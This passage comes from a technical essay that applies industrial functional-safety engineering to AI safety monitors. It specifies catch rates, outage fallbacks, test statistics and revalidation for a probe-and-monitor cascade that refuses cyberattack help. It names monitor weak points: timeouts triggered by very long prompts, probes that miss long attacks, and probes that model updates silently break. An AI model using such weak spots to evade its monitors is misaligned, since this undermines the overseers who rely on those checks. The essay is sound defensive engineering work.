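Engineers should also keep conveniences, such as actions that speed up the restart, out of the safety function, because the more the function does, the harder it is to demonstrate the required reliability. In an AI service, these conveniences would include giving a partial answer or explaining the refusal.

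### A specification for the running service

The table sets the pressure vessel beside the running service. The service's figures are illustrative, as are some of the vessel's.

| | Pressure vessel | Running service |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The vessel ruptures above 5 bar | The model gives usable help with a cyberattack |
| Design basis | The control valve sticks open | Text requests of up to 100,000 tokens, in one or more turns, from senders who reword refused requests but can't see the probe's scores |
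| Required performance | The trip fails at most once in 100 demands | The service stops at least 90% of harmful requests, and at least 75% in every listed class |
| Spurious trips | At most one in 15 years | At most 0.15% of harmless requests, and 2% of those from security professionals |
| Time allowed | 25 seconds from the trip threshold to a closed valve | Two seconds, before the user receives any of the reply |
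| Safe state | Shutdown valve closed | Draft deleted, fixed refusal sent, queued commands cancelled |
| Failure of the protection | Compensating measures for up to 72 hours, then shutdown | Text monitor checks all traffic for up to four hours, then the service stops |
| Bypass | Key lock and a time limit | Two named people, for at most one hour, with no access for the model or its agents |
| Reset | By hand, once operators know the cause | Automatic for the next request, by hand for a suspended account |

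The required catch rate depends on how much harm the operator will tolerate. This operator accepts at most 10 harmful replies a day from 100 harmful requests, so the whole chain from probe to refusal has to stop at least 90% of them. The minimum catch rate for each class limits what attackers can gain by looking for weak spots. If they all moved to a class with a catch rate of 75%, 25 harmful replies a day would get through.

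### From probe to refusal

The service can use the cascade from the section on combining detectors, in which a text monitor decides the 8% of requests that the probe leaves open. Suppose also that the software fails to carry out one refusal in 1,000. A day's harmful requests then end like this:

| Outcome | Harmful requests per day |
|---|---|
| Probe clears the request, model answers | 4 |
| Text monitor clears the request, model answers | 3 |
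| Alarm works, but the software delivers the reply anyway | 0.1 |
| User receives a refusal | 92.9 |

About 7 harmful replies a day remain, within the limit of 10. At $1,000 each, they do about $7,100 of damage, compared with $100,000 without monitoring. The 1,000 false alarms are 0.1% of harmless requests, and if each costs a user $2, they cost users $2,000 a day. Sending flagged requests to the weaker model instead would cut the cost of false alarms to $500, but the 93 flagged requests that are harmful would still do about $46,500 of damage.

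More than half of the remaining harm comes from the four requests that never reach the text monitor, so the operator should first try lowering the probe's lower threshold. Seven harmful replies a day add up to nearly 2,600 a year, which an operator might accept for crude phishing emails but not for attacks on hospitals.

### When the monitor itself fails

Suppose the probe stops working for 15 minutes. About 10,400 requests arrive in that time, and on average one of them is harmful. If the text monitor misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, the operator has these choices:

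| Response to the outage | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything unchecked | 1.0 | 0 | about $1,000 |
| Send everything to the text monitor | 0.1 | 104 | about $300 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 10,400 | about $21,000 |

Switching to the text monitor is the least disruptive option, like switching to a second sensor in a plant. But the text monitor normally reads only 8% of the traffic, so it would need about 12 times its usual capacity to read all of it. Without spare capacity, the service would have to accept fewer requests, much as the refinery in an earlier example ran its sulfur unit at a lower rate.

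Refusing everything looks wasteful here because the average unchecked answer does only $0.10 of harm. But it would be the cheapest response if each harmful reply did $1 million of damage. At $1,000 per harmful reply, it would become cheaper than answering unchecked if attackers noticed the outage and harmful requests rose about twentyfold.

A missing score on a single request needs a stricter rule, because an attacker may be able to cause a timeout with a very long prompt. The service should count the missing score as an alarm, which Marszal calls "vote to trip".

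The specification must also state who may switch the protection off. In 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that the car was running without Volvo's automatic braking system. Uber's own system had replaced it and braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. An operator who removes a text monitor because a new probe looks better takes a similar risk unless tests have shown that the probe catches what the text monitor caught.

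### How many tests a claim needs

The 3/n bound used earlier for false alarms also works for misses. If a monitor misses a share m of harmful requests, the probability that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a miss, the operator can claim a miss rate below 1%. A monitor that really missed 1% would produce such a clean result only about 5% of the time. Every miss raises the number of tests required:

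| Claimed miss rate | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 103 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10,511 |

The running service only has to show a miss rate below 10%, but 29 tests are too few to show this reliably. Its design misses 7% of harmful requests, so it would complete 29 tests without a miss only 12% of the time. With 1,000 tests and 70 misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 8.5%, which supports the claim. Each listed class also needs enough tests of its own.

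Testing cannot practically support much stronger claims. As calculated earlier, the weakest safety integrity level would allow this service to miss about one harmful request in 400,000. Supporting a claim that it meets this limit would take 1.2 million harmful test cases without a miss, which is as many harmful requests as the service receives in 33 years.

The formula also assumes independent cases. Testers might write 30 attacks and have a language model paraphrase each one ten times, producing 300 prompts. If the probe either catches or misses all ten versions of each attack, the testers have only 30 independent tests, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

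The claim doesn't hold if the tests don't represent live attacks. Suppose a probe catches 300 out of 300 short attacks but misses 88% of long ones, as the attention probe in the Gemini study did. If a tenth of live attacks are long, the true miss rate is at least 8.8%, although the tests seemed to show less than 1%. Testing more short attacks would tighten the bound without correcting the error. Reusing the tests causes a similar problem. Once engineers have adjusted the probe to catch the cases it missed, a perfect score on the same cases proves little, so they need new ones.

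Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe this gap in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They separate a measured claim from the useful claim that people draw from it, and they require a stated theory to connect the two. Here, "the probe caught 300 of 300 test attacks" is the measured claim, and "it misses fewer than 1% of live attacks" is the useful one. The connecting theory is that live attacks resemble the test attacks, which is hard to defend when attackers choose their requests in response to the probe.

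### Testing the live system

The operator of an AI service can run the equivalent of a plant's proof test by sending known harmful requests through the live system from test accounts. Checking only the probe's score would be like testing the transmitter but not the valve. A full test confirms that the score arrived, the text monitor ran when needed, the software deleted the draft, the account received the refusal, and the log recorded the case.

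The tests have to follow the same path as ordinary traffic. If the service stores its replies to repeated prompts, a test that always uses the same prompt may get a stored refusal without reaching the probe.

The operator should check that the equipment works by using blatant attacks that the probe normally catches by a wide margin, so that a single miss signals a fault. Measuring the miss rate requires realistic attacks. This design misses about 7% of those, so a single miss is only weak evidence of a fault.

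A silent failure goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. About 50 harmful requests would arrive in that time with daily tests, and about two with hourly tests. With tests every five minutes, a harmful request would arrive before anyone noticed the failure in about one in six cases. Testing that often adds only 288 requests to the day's million. The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends choosing the interval before designing the equipment, because less frequent tests may require more redundancy.

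A gap in the false alarms can also reveal a failure. The running service normally raises about 1,093 alarms a day, or about 11 every 15 minutes. If they arrived independently at a steady rate, only about one 15-minute period in 90,000 would have no alarms by chance, so a gap that long would almost certainly mean that something had broken.

### Why a new model needs a new validation

A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. In the first section's example, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) produced a score of 0.6 and an alarm. Suppose an update leaves the model's knowledge intact but swaps the first two entries, so that the same request now produces (−1, 2, 0.5). With the old weights, the score is

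0.8 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.9

and the probe stays silent. The information is still there, but the probe reads it incorrectly. Real updates change thousands of entries by different amounts, so some probes may need only a new threshold and others complete retraining.

The operator should treat the model and its probe as one product with a shared version number. Before release, the new pair can process a copy of live traffic without controlling any replies. The operator then repeats the tests on harmful and harmless cases, switches both parts together and keeps the old pair ready in case the new one fails. The operator must also retest the whole chain after changing the text monitor or the fallback model.

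A specification can become outdated even if the equipment stays the same. The guidance calls for periodic reviews of the assumed failure rates and of how often demands occur. If harmful requests to the running service doubled to 200 a day, the same 7% miss rate would produce 14 harmful replies a day, more than the limit of 10.

### Repairing the fault after the trip

Once a trip has removed the flagged reply, the rest of the work is less urgent. Repair starts with a record of the request, the versions of the model and probe, the scores, the text monitor's decision and what the user finally received. Without the version numbers, engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault. The record may contain private or dangerous text, so the operator has to limit who can read it and for how long.

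Misses are much harder to collect than alarms. In the running service, about one in 230,000 requests that the probe clears is harmful, as is about one in 26,000 that the text monitor clears, so reading a random sample would find almost no misses. Better places to look are abuse reports, paid attempts to break the system, and other conversations from accounts that have already sent a confirmed attack.

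Finding the cause matters because different faults need different repairs. Suppose the text monitor cleared three attacks, and engineers find from the records that all three conversations exceeded its input limit, so it never received the harmful part. Retraining the monitor would not help. Engineers need to change the software that passes it the text. If the monitor received the harmful part but misclassified it, new training examples may help. If the model itself should have refused, engineers can train it to do so, while keeping the deployed probe out of the training reward for the reasons given in the section on evasion.

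A repair that retrains the model can also disable the probe that found the fault. Before the repaired system returns to service, it should pass the new cases, all the old ones and a large set of harmless requests. The guidance for plants recommends an assessment by someone independent of the project team before the system faces a real hazard. An AI operator could follow the same rule, since the engineers who made a repair are poorly placed to notice what it broke.

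### What safety engineers think of the transfer

Bloomfield and Rushby support much of this approach but worry about an earlier stage, the writing of requirements. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its specification, and they trace such accidents to the requirements instead. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor. The running service could likewise meet every figure in its specification and still cause harm if the operator forgot that users can also upload images.

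They add that developers of general-purpose models don't know how people will use them, which makes hazards and requirements hard to define. The company that runs the triage service has to define them because, unlike the model's developer, it knows that a missed stroke is a hazard and that a nurse is on duty.

When engineers have only weak assurance for a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *guard*, a separate component that checks its behavior while it runs. A guard suits tasks whose answers are hard to produce but easy to check. They object to relying on fine-tuning alone, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

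Their argument supports separate protection more than it supports probes. The guards they describe are relatively simple, and engineers can establish with high confidence that such guards work. They can often rely on a few external measurements, such as the flows, temperatures and pressures around a reactor core, without detailed monitoring inside it. A probe, by contrast, is a learned component that reads the interior of another learned component. A spending limit in ordinary code fits their description much better. The probe is still worth having, but the operator can't claim that it is as reliable as a reactor's protection system.

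Bloomfield and Rushby also describe four conditions a system can be in: working normally, in error, stopped in a safe or low-loss state, or failed with a loss. Fault tolerance can return a system from error to normal operation without interrupting the service, and they want designers of critical AI systems to consider every such transition. Their recommendation favors the moderate form of the thesis over the strong form.

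Their doubts about quantifying safety are more serious. They write that random testing, attacks by hired testers and similar methods "deliver very low confidence" when nobody understands how a component works. They argue that adding a different second detector probably makes the system safer, but that it's hard to say by how much, because engineers can't assume that the two fail independently. Ladkin points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle software whose internal workings engineers can't analyze, though he is discussing learned components such as adaptive flight controllers, not language models. Statistical methods could in theory fill the gap, but he calls their use for safety software controversial.

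These objections weaken an ambitious claim more than a modest one. A thousand well-chosen tests are reasonable evidence that a monitor stops nine in ten attacks of the kinds tested, but no evidence that it fails only about once in a billion hours, as aviation requires. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that engineers can't reach such rates by trying harder with everyday methods.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, also proposes a safety case that covers the complete system around an AI component, whether the component is narrow or general-purpose. The university's *New white paper* (2024) announces a study of AI "guardrails". It suggests that the popular concept may be too simple and that safety engineering may offer more specific and detailed ways to control risk. An assessor who is told only that a service has a guardrail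 still does not know its miss rate, its fallback or what happens during an outage.

People who build safety equipment are cautious about AI but haven't ruled it out. Michael Kindermann is head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German maker of industrial sensors. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), he writes that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He adds that at some point he might have to explain why he hadn't used it. Even for protection too weak to reach the lowest safety integrity level, he wants managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works. An AI operator can provide the first two immediately.

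### Standards and law

The main international document so far is *Artificial intelligence* (2024), or TR 5469, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions. As Ladkin explains, it contains guidance but no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a sign of what the profession considers good practice.

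A three-part successor, TS 22440, will add requirements. Part 1 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional protection for a system that uses AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice. In the running service, the probe is AI inside a safety function, and a spending limit in ordinary code is conventional protection. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 gives examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

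The general standard, IEC 61508, is further along. The IEC registered the third edition of the standard's software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on the part covering complete electronic systems. None of this gives an operator a formula for a probe's reliability.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate, interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that allows the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emergency patient triage, so operators need to check which date applies to them.

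Article 14 concerns a person's ability to stop the system, so an automatic trip alone doesn't satisfy it. The Act doesn't define a safe state for each system. For the triage service, the stop procedure would also have to pass waiting messages to a nurse and tell patients how to get urgent help.
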